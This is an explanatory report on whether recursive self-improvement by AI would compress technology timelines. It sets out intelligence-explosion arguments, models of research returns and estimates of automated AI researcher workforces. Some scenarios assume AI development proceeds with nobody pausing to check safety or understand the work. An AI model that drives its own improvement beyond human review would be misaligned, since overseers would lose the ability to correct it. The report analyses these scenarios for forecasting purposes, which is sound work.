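# Would self-improving AI collapse technology timelines, and how much weight should forecasters give it?

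## What it would mean for self-improving AI to bring technologies forward

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more with building the next ones. If this process became fast enough, years of AI progress might happen in months. Some researchers expect the rest of science and technology to speed up as a result, and that possibility makes it harder to forecast when a technology will arrive.

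A forecaster might expect the first commercial fusion power plant around 2056 and a treatment that slows human ageing some years later. Both dates rest on the assumption, usually unstated, that people will keep doing the research at roughly the pace of the past. If there is a real chance that AI systems will do most of it instead, how much earlier should the dates be?

Forecasts like these are technology timelines, and they work best as probabilities by date, such as a 10% chance of a working fusion plant by 2040, 50% by 2056 and 80% by 2080. A forecast of a single year could miss much of the effect of self-improving AI, which might barely shift the 50% date and still add a good deal to the chance of an early arrival.

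Informed people take the possibility seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, says that very fast AI progress could bring benefits such as medical cures forward by years or decades. But it also says that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much. Both statements can be true, and most of the difficulty is in judging how large the speed-up would be.

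### Good's argument and the gap in it

The idea is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated 1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far outperforms any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

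Good's argument goes wrong at the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, and the next improvement might be much harder to find. Good needs a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers supplied in 2010 and called the "proportionality thesis". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the thesis as holding that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This may be true, but the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee it.

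The argument could fail if the returns to research diminish fast enough. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a world in which the gain from research grows only with the logarithm of the effort. With logarithms to base ten, a million units of effort yield a gain of 6. Adding those 6 units to the effort raises it to 1,000,006, which yields about 6.0000026. Each round still does better than the one before, but after the first round the improvement is negligible. Yudkowsky calls this case the "intelligence fizzle", though he defends the explosive outcome later in the same paper.

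Software that improves itself does not always keep improving. A compiler translates human-written code into instructions for a chip, and programmers can run an optimising compiler on its own code. This makes the compiler faster but no better at optimising, so running it on itself again gains little or nothing. A commenter under *sustained strong recursion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains more generally that a process applied to itself can stall as long as its output is flat or bounded.

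Yudkowsky illustrates the missing quantity with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. As the team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time, because each neutron led on average to fewer than one new neutron. Once the average passed one, the level kept climbing. At 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes, and only that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If prompt neutrons, the ones released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the strength of a loop and its generation time, the time one trip round it takes. Yudkowsky offers the pile as a simple case to think with and says outright that he is not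 arguing from analogy. He is right not to, because uranium does not get harder to split as the neutron count rises.

Yudkowsky was using the term "recursive self-improvement" by 2001, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits him with popularising it and plausibly with coining it. His debate with the economist Robin Hanson over the idea became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden, explosive take-off.

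### Four things that share one name

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" was used mostly by specialists until mid-2026, when, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *RSI Is the New AGI*, a report by Anthropic on its own productivity gains led to its spread across social media. By then it had several meanings. Researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, note that everyone who uses the term means some feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Some people mean only that, while others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help.

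The broad sense of the term is the most useful for forecasting because it leaves the outcome open. Ord (2026) uses it this way in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, to cover cases where capabilities explode, cases where progress runs some multiple faster, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. But the term tends to blur four things that need to be distinguished: feedback, full automation, self-sustaining acceleration and an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define each of them, or something close to it, and a savings account is a fair everyday model of all four.

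Feedback means that a system's output later becomes an input to the same system, as when interest left in an account earns more interest. Nearly every technology has some feedback. Chan and colleagues give the example of better computer chips, which run better chip-design tools. AI has had feedback for a long time, so forecasters can infer very little about the future from its presence alone.

Full automation of AI R&D means that AI systems do all the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, from writing the training code and preparing the data to choosing and running the experiments. This does not by itself raise the rate at which AI improves. People often go from "AI does all the work" to "progress takes off" without justifying the step, and Cunningham and colleagues give Good's argument as an example. They also distinguish automation from automatability, the point at which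 AI could match the improvements human researchers make at equal cost. A company might pass that point and still keep its researchers because of regulation or slow adoption.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers, in compute (computing hardware and the calculations done on it) or in any other outside input. This requires the percentage rate of growth to rise as the technology improves. If the rate stays constant, progress is exponential, and if it falls, progress fades. Whether AI research yields enough to raise the rate is an empirical question, which economists express in a growth equation. Acceleration in one year also doesn't guarantee acceleration in the next. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", which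 end when the parts AI cannot help with start to limit overall progress.

The two September 2026 papers use the term "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues use it for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it for an observable event in which AI-driven progress compresses years of advances into months or less.

Growth can accelerate greatly without ever becoming infinite, as a bank account illustrates. At a fixed 5% a year, compounded continuously, the balance doubles about every 14 years. If the rate instead starts at 5% and rises in proportion to the balance, the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, and the next two and a half, and on paper the balance becomes infinite at year 20. No bank could pay that, so the rule must break before then. But late in the nineteenth year, when the balance is sixteen times its starting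 value, the next doubling takes less than eight months, compared with ten years for the first.

From here on, this report uses "intelligence explosion" in Chan and colleagues' sense and "finite-time singularity" for the infinity in the equations. It separates the two because a forecaster who waited for evidence of a singularity could miss decades of compressed progress. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and he shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in finite time.

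Chan and colleagues consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion, meaning one that comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of hardware stays roughly fixed. Such acceleration is not sufficient, because progress could accelerate so gradually that it reached a physical limit before years of progress were compressed into months. They focus on software because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas new hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

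### A jump is different from a steep slope

A discontinuity is a jump far above the previous trend, such as an inheritance that arrives in the account overnight. The rising interest rate doesn't produce one, however large the balance becomes, because each day's balance over those nineteen years followed from the previous day's.

Yudkowsky predicted a discontinuity at the point where an AI understands how to do AI theory the way human researchers do, in a passage that a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *hard takeoff*. Others expect a more gradual acceleration, which could still be rapid. In a 2018 test that Cunningham quotes, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls take-off "slow" if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. Hanson, writing in 2008, put the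 world economy's doubling time at around 15 years, so Christiano's slow take-off would have the economy growing about four times as fast as it did then, before accelerating further.

AI progress could therefore be continuous and still be fast enough to bring a fusion plant forward by decades. But if progress is continuous, forecasters who track it can revise their dates in time, whereas a sudden jump would give them no warning.

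### From faster AI research to an earlier date

For self-improving AI to bring the fusion plant or the ageing treatment forward in the dramatic way, four claims have to hold, each building on the ones before:

1. AI systems take over AI R&D, or very nearly all of it.
2. The loop accelerates, so that better AI makes AI research faster, and by a growing margin.
3. The gains reach science and engineering in general, beyond the skills that make AI better.
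4. Experiments, factories and regulators keep up with the flow of new designs and discoveries.

Arguments about self-improving AI mostly concern automation and acceleration, because existing theory addresses these and AI companies have begun to publish figures on them. Even if both occur, a technology might not arrive any sooner.

This could happen if the acceleration stays narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, the skills that help to find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy. The self-improvement loop needs only narrow capabilities. An AI system can test a change to a training program by running it, so it gets quick, clear feedback on its own research. Chan and colleagues point out that feedback in biology may be slower, noisier and more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the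 near term than a broad one. They can imagine long-standing mathematical puzzles being solved and computational chemistry leading to new materials, while messier fields progress slowly. The narrow gains might spill over in time. Until they do, AI could improve rapidly by every measure its developers use without giving fusion forecasters a reason to change their estimates.

The other way is that the gains do reach fusion research, but research is the smaller part of the wait. Suppose, using invented figures, that the thirty years to the fusion plant include twelve years of research and design, then eighteen years of building test facilities, qualifying materials, licensing and constructing the plant. AI that made research ten times faster from tomorrow would cut the twelve years to a little over one, and the plant would arrive in about nineteen years instead of thirty. If the speed-up began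 only after five years of ordinary work, the total would be nearly twenty-four. Even if AI made research a thousand times faster, the plant would still be more than eighteen years away, unless the later stages sped up as well.

The ageing treatment has a harder version of the same problem. A trial of a drug that slows ageing has to wait while the people in it age, unless regulators accept some earlier sign that the drug is working. AI might find such a sign, or design a drug so effective that a short trial is enough. Chan and colleagues argue that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because people would still have to run experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. How much each of these delays a technology will vary, so no single number of years can describe how far self-improving AI would bring technologies forward. Software that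 needs no factory or licence could arrive almost as fast as AI could write it.

AI can also bring technologies forward without an intelligence explosion. Even if it keeps improving at its present pace, it may help to design reactors and screen drugs, and a careful forecaster will already have allowed for some of that. An explosion therefore adds to the forecast only the speedup beyond ordinary AI progress, which is smaller than the speedup relative to a world without AI.

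Researchers who accept these definitions still disagree about how far along the chain events will go. Some expect AI to take over its own development, improve explosively, and then compress decades of scientific and technological progress into a few years. Others expect the loop to speed progress up greatly, perhaps to several times the old pace, before diminishing returns, scarce compute or slow physical work limit the gain. A third group expects AI to spread gradually through research and the economy, at a pace set by people and institutions, so that most technology timelines shift little beyond what existing trends already imply.

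## The case that decades of progress would fit into a few years

Good researchers are scarce, and raising and training one takes nearly thirty years. People who expect decades of progress to fit into a few years think AI could end this scarcity. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, its developer can run as many copies as the available chips can support, and those copies can start work on a better system.

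Eth and Davidson (2025) make this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They suppose that AI systems can do everything a remote worker at a leading AI company does and, to make the case harder, that the company's stock of chips then stops growing. If AI could still improve faster and faster, the years it takes to build chip factories would not prevent the acceleration. Much of AI progress comes from software, which here includes the design of the neural network, the training method, the data, and "scaffolding", the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or split up a task. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, which means the same performance then needs only half the compute.

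### Twenty million researchers

Training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained the first automated researcher could then run a great many copies. In early 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for a leading model of the time, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years.

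Chan and colleagues get a similar number from daily output. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ (ten trillion) of them a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10⁵ (half a million) tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. The size of the workforce follows by division:

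10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is twenty million, and they allow for a tenfold error either way. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems do. But Eth and Davidson say the first such systems might instead have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect better software to bring the cost down soon afterward.

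The division may overstate the number of AI researchers in other ways too. Eth and Davidson mention evidence that AI systems can beat experts at some AI research tasks in two hours, but that people do better when both have more time. Half a million tokens may therefore produce less than a full day of expert work. The figure of twenty million also assumes that OpenAI devotes all its capacity to these researchers. If it kept nine-tenths for paying customers, two million would remain. But only several such errors together, or one enormous one, would bring the number down to the thousands of people who do the work now.

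A workforce thousands of times larger would not make progress thousands of times faster, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share the chips they use for experiments. It is hard to say how much faster progress would be. Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case and suggest that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth of their present researchers, or if those researchers worked at a tenth of the speed.

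### Why the gains might compound

More researchers would give AI progress a single boost. For progress to keep accelerating, the workforce has to keep growing faster than the research gets harder.

Eth and Davidson show the difference with a toy model in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three times as many papers, the two researchers need three months to write all six. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing even though the workforce keeps growing.

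Now suppose that each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and the third takes a little over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to eight months, when the model reaches a finite-time singularity, though physical limits would slow progress before then. Research gets harder in both versions, but doublings speed up only if each needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

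Outside the toy model, whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is how many times software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess, with hardware fixed, is that r is between 0.5 and 2, so either outcome is possible.

Even if self-improvement eventually fizzled, it could be fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, and software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with the current yearly gain in leading AI systems from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. The gain would also come when AI could already run its own research.

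They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", though they are not confident either way. Chan and colleagues, writing eighteen months later with much more evidence of automation, are about as guarded. They see a coherent pathway to a software-driven intelligence explosion that fits the existing evidence. In their view, the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to trigger one, but the newest systems are probably getting close. They think people should take seriously even the possibility that AI R&D will be fully automated within a few years. They calculate that if r then stayed at its central historical estimates and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

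They give two reasons why this loop could be stronger than those of earlier technologies. In older loops, such as the one in chip design, engineers still did most of the work. As AI systems replace people in more of the research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of it. The workforce could also grow very quickly. If research were fully automated, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce a hundredfold in months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

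The paper by Chan and colleagues has prominent co-authors, which shows that this is no longer a fringe view. Their support is weaker evidence that the view is correct, because Eth and Davidson are also co-authors and the paper largely repeats an argument those two had already made.

### How fast, and for how long

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to quantify the outcome. Their scenario begins when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gives the company 900 times as much thinking. Its compute stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. The outcome depends on four inputs, and they choose a range for each.

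| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r), adjusted for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p): how many times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

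The initial speed-up is far smaller than 900 because of duplicated work and shared chips. Davidson and Houlden draw partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose overall guesses imply that software progress would be about 10 times faster. When the same researchers estimated each source of gain separately, their estimates implied 28 times faster. A simple economic model gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median of 8 times to be cautious, partly because earlier and weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

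Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits of software by starting from the human brain. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up and learns, though the true ratio could be a hundred times smaller or larger. Then they guess that a learning system given better teaching material and freed from biological constraints could surpass the brain by a further factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion. Together these estimates leave room for training to become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient. Better software and more chips have recently combined to multiply effective training compute by about ten each year, so Davidson and Houlden count each factor of ten as one year of progress, which gives the 6 to 16 years in the table. They admit that these estimates involve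 a fair amount of guesswork.

Adding researchers who work in parallel brings low returns throughout the range. At the median, doubling their number speeds up the work by only about 23%.

The simulation picks a value for each input at random from its range and then steps forward one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, in a measure that counts gains in ability as well as efficiency. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about eleven days. The time for each later doubling follows from the one before:

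next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

At the median values the multiplier is about 0.97, so the second doubling takes 3% less time than the first. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, which Davidson and Houlden set so that r reaches zero at the limit of software. In the median case r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress slows from then on. Progress speeds up much more in a run that starts with r at 2.5, where the pace doubles after about five doublings of software, or less than two months.

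They repeat this with many random draws and count how often a given amount of progress fits into a given time. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, and they hold compute fixed, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, a barely coherent language model, to ChatGPT.

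These odds depend less on the feedback loop than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. If the initial speed-up persisted without accelerating, software progress six times faster than before would be enough to fit three years of AI progress into one, and twenty times faster would be enough to fit ten. Davidson and Houlden's range gives about a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is more than sixfold and a 17% chance that it is more than twentyfold. The last column below extends this arithmetic, ignoring the limits of software.

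| AI progress | Time | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the initial speed-up just persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a whole year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade roughly cancel out. The feedback loop matters more over short periods, doubling the chance of three years' progress in four months. A reader could therefore doubt that AI progress would speed up further AI progress and still accept the headline figure of 60%. Doubt about the initial speed-up is a stronger reason to reject that figure, since the evidence for the speed-up is mostly expert guesses and simple models.

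Davidson and Houlden warn of "garbage in, garbage out" and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. Their estimates assume that compute stays fixed, which makes them too low, since AI companies would probably keep buying chips. But they also assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in the past, which may be too optimistic. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before taking it over. The chance of ten years' progress in one rose to 32%, though they think this is because they gave that version more favourable inputs. They stand by a looser conclusion, that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times faster than before and might be more than ten times faster, but that thirty times faster would take a fundamentally new kind of AI.

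The 60% is also conditional on full automation and on nobody slowing progress afterwards. A forecaster who gives full automation by 2035 a 50% chance should put only about a 30% chance on it arriving by then and leading to three years of progress in one year.

### From better AI to a century of technology in a decade

The claim that science and technology would speed up along with AI rests on a separate argument, which MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set out in detail in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later, and astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929.

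The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold. They get this figure by multiplying two trends. The compute available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it supports about ten times as much AI work as the year before. They infer the second trend partly from falling prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04.

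MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. That is true of the annual percentages (2,400% against 4%) but exaggerates the gap. On these figures, AI research effort doubles about every eleven weeks and human research effort about every eighteen years, so AI's doubling time is about eighty times shorter. That difference is still huge, but it matters little until parity, when AI systems together do as much research thinking as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades and think it could come well within one.

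Fitting a century of progress into a decade would take more than ten times as much research, because discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out and because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. Using a standard model of economic growth, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade. A rough check gives a similar answer. At 4% a year, human research effort would grow about fiftyfold in a century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time would take at least ten times as much effort at each stage, so effort would have to grow at least 500-fold.

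They compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, and in the aggressive one it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold. Since research also needs experiments, equipment and people to do physical work, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten, to 10,000-fold. Both scenarios still far exceed it.

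In the conservative scenario, AI companies have stopped scaling up training runs, and there is no self-improvement loop in which AI accelerates its own development. The scenario still requires a thousandfold increase in the compute that runs AI systems and a ten-thousandfold improvement in algorithms. But if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, technology could speed up enormously even if Eth and Davidson are wrong about the loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the loop roughly even odds.

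The weakest number in the calculation is the tenfold allowance for physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume it for the sake of argument and do not derive it from data on how long experiments take. They defend the idea behind it by arguing that, with so much thinking available, AI systems could design each experiment with extreme care, get far more out of existing data, and replace some laboratory work with simulations. The systems could also manage people, and later robots, who ran many more experiments at the same time. AI researchers could train for the equivalent of a million years on one branch of mathematics, or master many fields at once.

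Their other reply is that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could happen in a decade with no progress at all in medicine or high-energy physics, provided that mathematics, computer science and computational biology moved fast enough. This may defend the claim about average progress, but it limits what a forecaster can conclude about any one technology. Someone who accepted the whole argument still could not divide the thirty-year wait for fusion by ten, because fusion might be one of the fields that lag behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to gain less than most fields.

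MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss very ambitious technologies, including medical advances that greatly extend healthy life, swarms of insect-sized drones, industry in space, and atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. They also expect robots to become skilled enough to build factories, power plants and more robots, so that industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. This "industrial explosion" would supply more chips and electricity for AI, and it is their main answer to the worry that physical production would slow progress. They expect the explosion to start fairly gradually because people would have to build the first robots. In a footnote, they add that a century of progress in a decade "may well be an understatement".

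### What the view has to assume

The full version of this view needs all the assumptions below, though not everyone who holds the view relies on every one. The assumptions divide the path from automated research to finished technologies into parts that can be tested against evidence.

1. AI systems can do all or very nearly all of AI R&D, including the choice of what to try next. If people still have to step in often, the workforce is only as fast as they are.
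2. An expert-level AI researcher is cheap enough to run that one company can afford a workforce far larger than its present one.
3. That workforce makes software progress several times faster from the start, even though its members have to share a fixed stock of chips.
4. Improvements do not get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Sustained acceleration depends on this, although a single very fast year does not.
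5. Experiments and training runs can become shorter or smaller as the pace rises.
6. Software is still a long way from its limits when full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden's lowest figure is a millionfold improvement in efficiency.
7. The gains spread to other sciences, where extra thinking makes up for slow experiments, and factories, clinical trials and regulators keep up.
8. Companies and governments let the process run. Davidson and Houlden leave out pauses for safety or legal review, and MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a path on which nobody agrees to slow down.

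## The case for a large but limited speed-up

Some people doubt that AI progress would keep accelerating but still expect automated research to cause a burst of faster progress that brings some technologies forward by years. But they think technologies that need long experiments or heavy construction will arrive only a little sooner.

### A jump that fades

If an AI company replaced its researchers with a far larger and faster AI workforce, its software would immediately start improving faster, even if r, the returns to research effort, were too low to keep the pace rising.

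A technical note posted in 2026 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, models a loop that fades. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post signed "Marlow", reports that the note uses an r of 0.7, below the 1 that acceleration requires. The model still produced 3.5 years of AI progress in the first year after full automation, with no growth in compute.

Davidson and Houlden's formula shows how such a jump would fade. The table below uses their median values for the initial speed-up (eightfold) and the returns to parallel labour, but lowers r to a constant 0.7. Each doubling of software then takes about 9% longer than the one before.

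| Doubling of software | Time it takes | Time since automation | Pace compared with before automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11 days | 11 days | 8 times |
| 5th | 16 days | 69 days | 5.6 times |
| 10th | 25 days | 176 days | 3.6 times |
| 15th | 40 days | 344 days | 2.3 times |
| 24th | 89 days | 2.5 years | about the same |

In this scenario, software doubles more than fifteen times in the first year after automation, compared with four times a year before it. That is nearly four years of software progress at the earlier pace, or nearly two years of AI progress if software accounts for half of the total. After two and a half years, the pace is back to its pre-automation level and still falling.

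The fade is gentler than in the earlier example with r at 0.7, where each doubling took 35% longer than the last. That example assumed that doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of research. If extra researchers add much less than that, r can be as high as 0.7 only if research also gets harder much more slowly.

The table's two years are well below the note's 3.5, and a bigger first jump could explain the difference. With the same fade, the first year would bring about 3.6 years of AI progress if the jump were 32-fold, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, but only about nine months if it were twofold, the bottom.

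The case for a large speed-up rests partly on a thought experiment. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI lab with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects that lab to make much less progress on algorithms should expect a lab with a huge number of automated researchers to make much more. This is reasonable, but the loss and the gain need not be the same size. Companies choose how many researchers to hire based on the chips they have. Losing most of the staff might leave chips idle, while adding ten times as many researchers might leave the new ones waiting to run experiments.

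### The gain that lasts

In practice, companies would probably keep buying chips, which would keep the pace from fading. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson estimates the lasting speed-up if compute keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. He credits Ryan Greenblatt with the point that automation would speed up AI progress even without an explosion.

Part of the gain comes from an AI workforce growing faster than companies can hire human researchers. The number of AI researchers grows with the compute available to run them, and larger training runs also make each one more productive.

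The loop multiplies this gain even when it is too weak to accelerate. Suppose r is 0.5, counting only the returns to research thinking and not to extra experiments. If new chips supply 1% more thinking, software gets 0.5% better. This supplies another 0.5% of thinking, which improves software by a further 0.25%, and so on. The improvements add up to 1%, twice the initial 0.5%. The loop multiplies progress by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 5 when r is 0.8. The multiplier grows without limit as r approaches 1, and the formula doesn't apply when r is 1 or more.

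Davidson's quick best guesses imply that software progress would become 3.3 times faster. He attributes half of AI progress to software and half to growth in compute, which would continue at its old rate, so overall AI progress would become a little over twice as fast. Ten years would then produce about as much progress as 21 years at the old pace. If chip growth had already slowed by the time AI took over the research, the multiple would apply to a slower pace and the gain would be smaller.

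The gain could also be smaller if AI systems think quickly but learn slowly. Today's language models acquire many of their deeper skills during training. An AI system doing research might not get much better at a new kind of problem until the next model was trained, however fast it could reason.

Progress could exceed these estimates too. Researchers at METR list several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, compute and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

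### Where more intelligence stops helping

Better AI brings other technologies forward only to the extent that a lack of intelligence was holding them back. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, tries to judge how often that is the case. He assumes AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on their own for weeks, and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His predictions cover the five to ten years after such systems exist.

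He thinks they would add more than a little, and says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress. But he doesn't think they would transform the world within days, because people would still have to build hardware and run biological experiments.

To find the answer in between, Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot. He suggests similarly asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", which are low wherever something else the task needs is in short supply.

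Amodei lists five things that might limit the speed-up. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at a fixed rate and many experiments have to follow one another. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. Fourth, laws, habits and the behaviour of governments can slow progress, and Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Fifth, physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can change.

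Most of the other constraints loosen with time. AI could not deduce missing accelerator data, but it could help build a bigger accelerator or find laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments. Amodei therefore expects the constraints to limit progress most at first. In the fading loop, however, AI improves fastest at the start, so other technologies might see their largest gains after AI progress had begun to slow.

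### The compressed 21st century

Amodei estimates that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei first claims that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that comes from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also notes that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries. He infers that skill matters more than long experiments, and that many more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. Because many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI systems could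 work on them at the same time.

Amodei calls the estimate a guess, and his evidence is weaker than it looks. CRISPR seems an obvious missed opportunity only in hindsight. In the 1980s it was one of many oddities, and a smarter biologist might still have needed years of experiments to find out which ones were useful.

He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress fitting into five to ten. These views are consistent if each project needs several rounds of experiments, and each round takes a minimum time, but thousands of projects can run at once. A technology that depends on such experiments would then not arrive in the first few months, however many arrived later.

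Amodei expects clinical trials to get shorter, because much of their length comes from testing drugs that barely work. Detecting a small benefit takes a huge trial, whereas regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. If AI designed drugs with large effects, he thinks each one could realistically take about a year. He predicts that AI will eliminate most cancer and even double the human lifespan. He thinks the most important need for treatments that slow ageing may be reliable biomarkers, measurable signs of ageing that would shorten the trials. Even with powerful AI, he does not expect mind uploading, the copying of a brain into software, within the five-to-ten-year window.

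Amodei's figures for biology are as large as MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade, but those two expect drug development to gain less than most fields. Amodei belongs in the middle group because he thinks the outside world limits the pace of progress differently in each field.

Amodei is as hopeful about medicine as before, but he now wants AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In 2024 he counted those years from the arrival of powerful AI, so he seems to think it is now here or close. He also says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports his view that recursive self-improvement is "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet in fully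 autonomous form.

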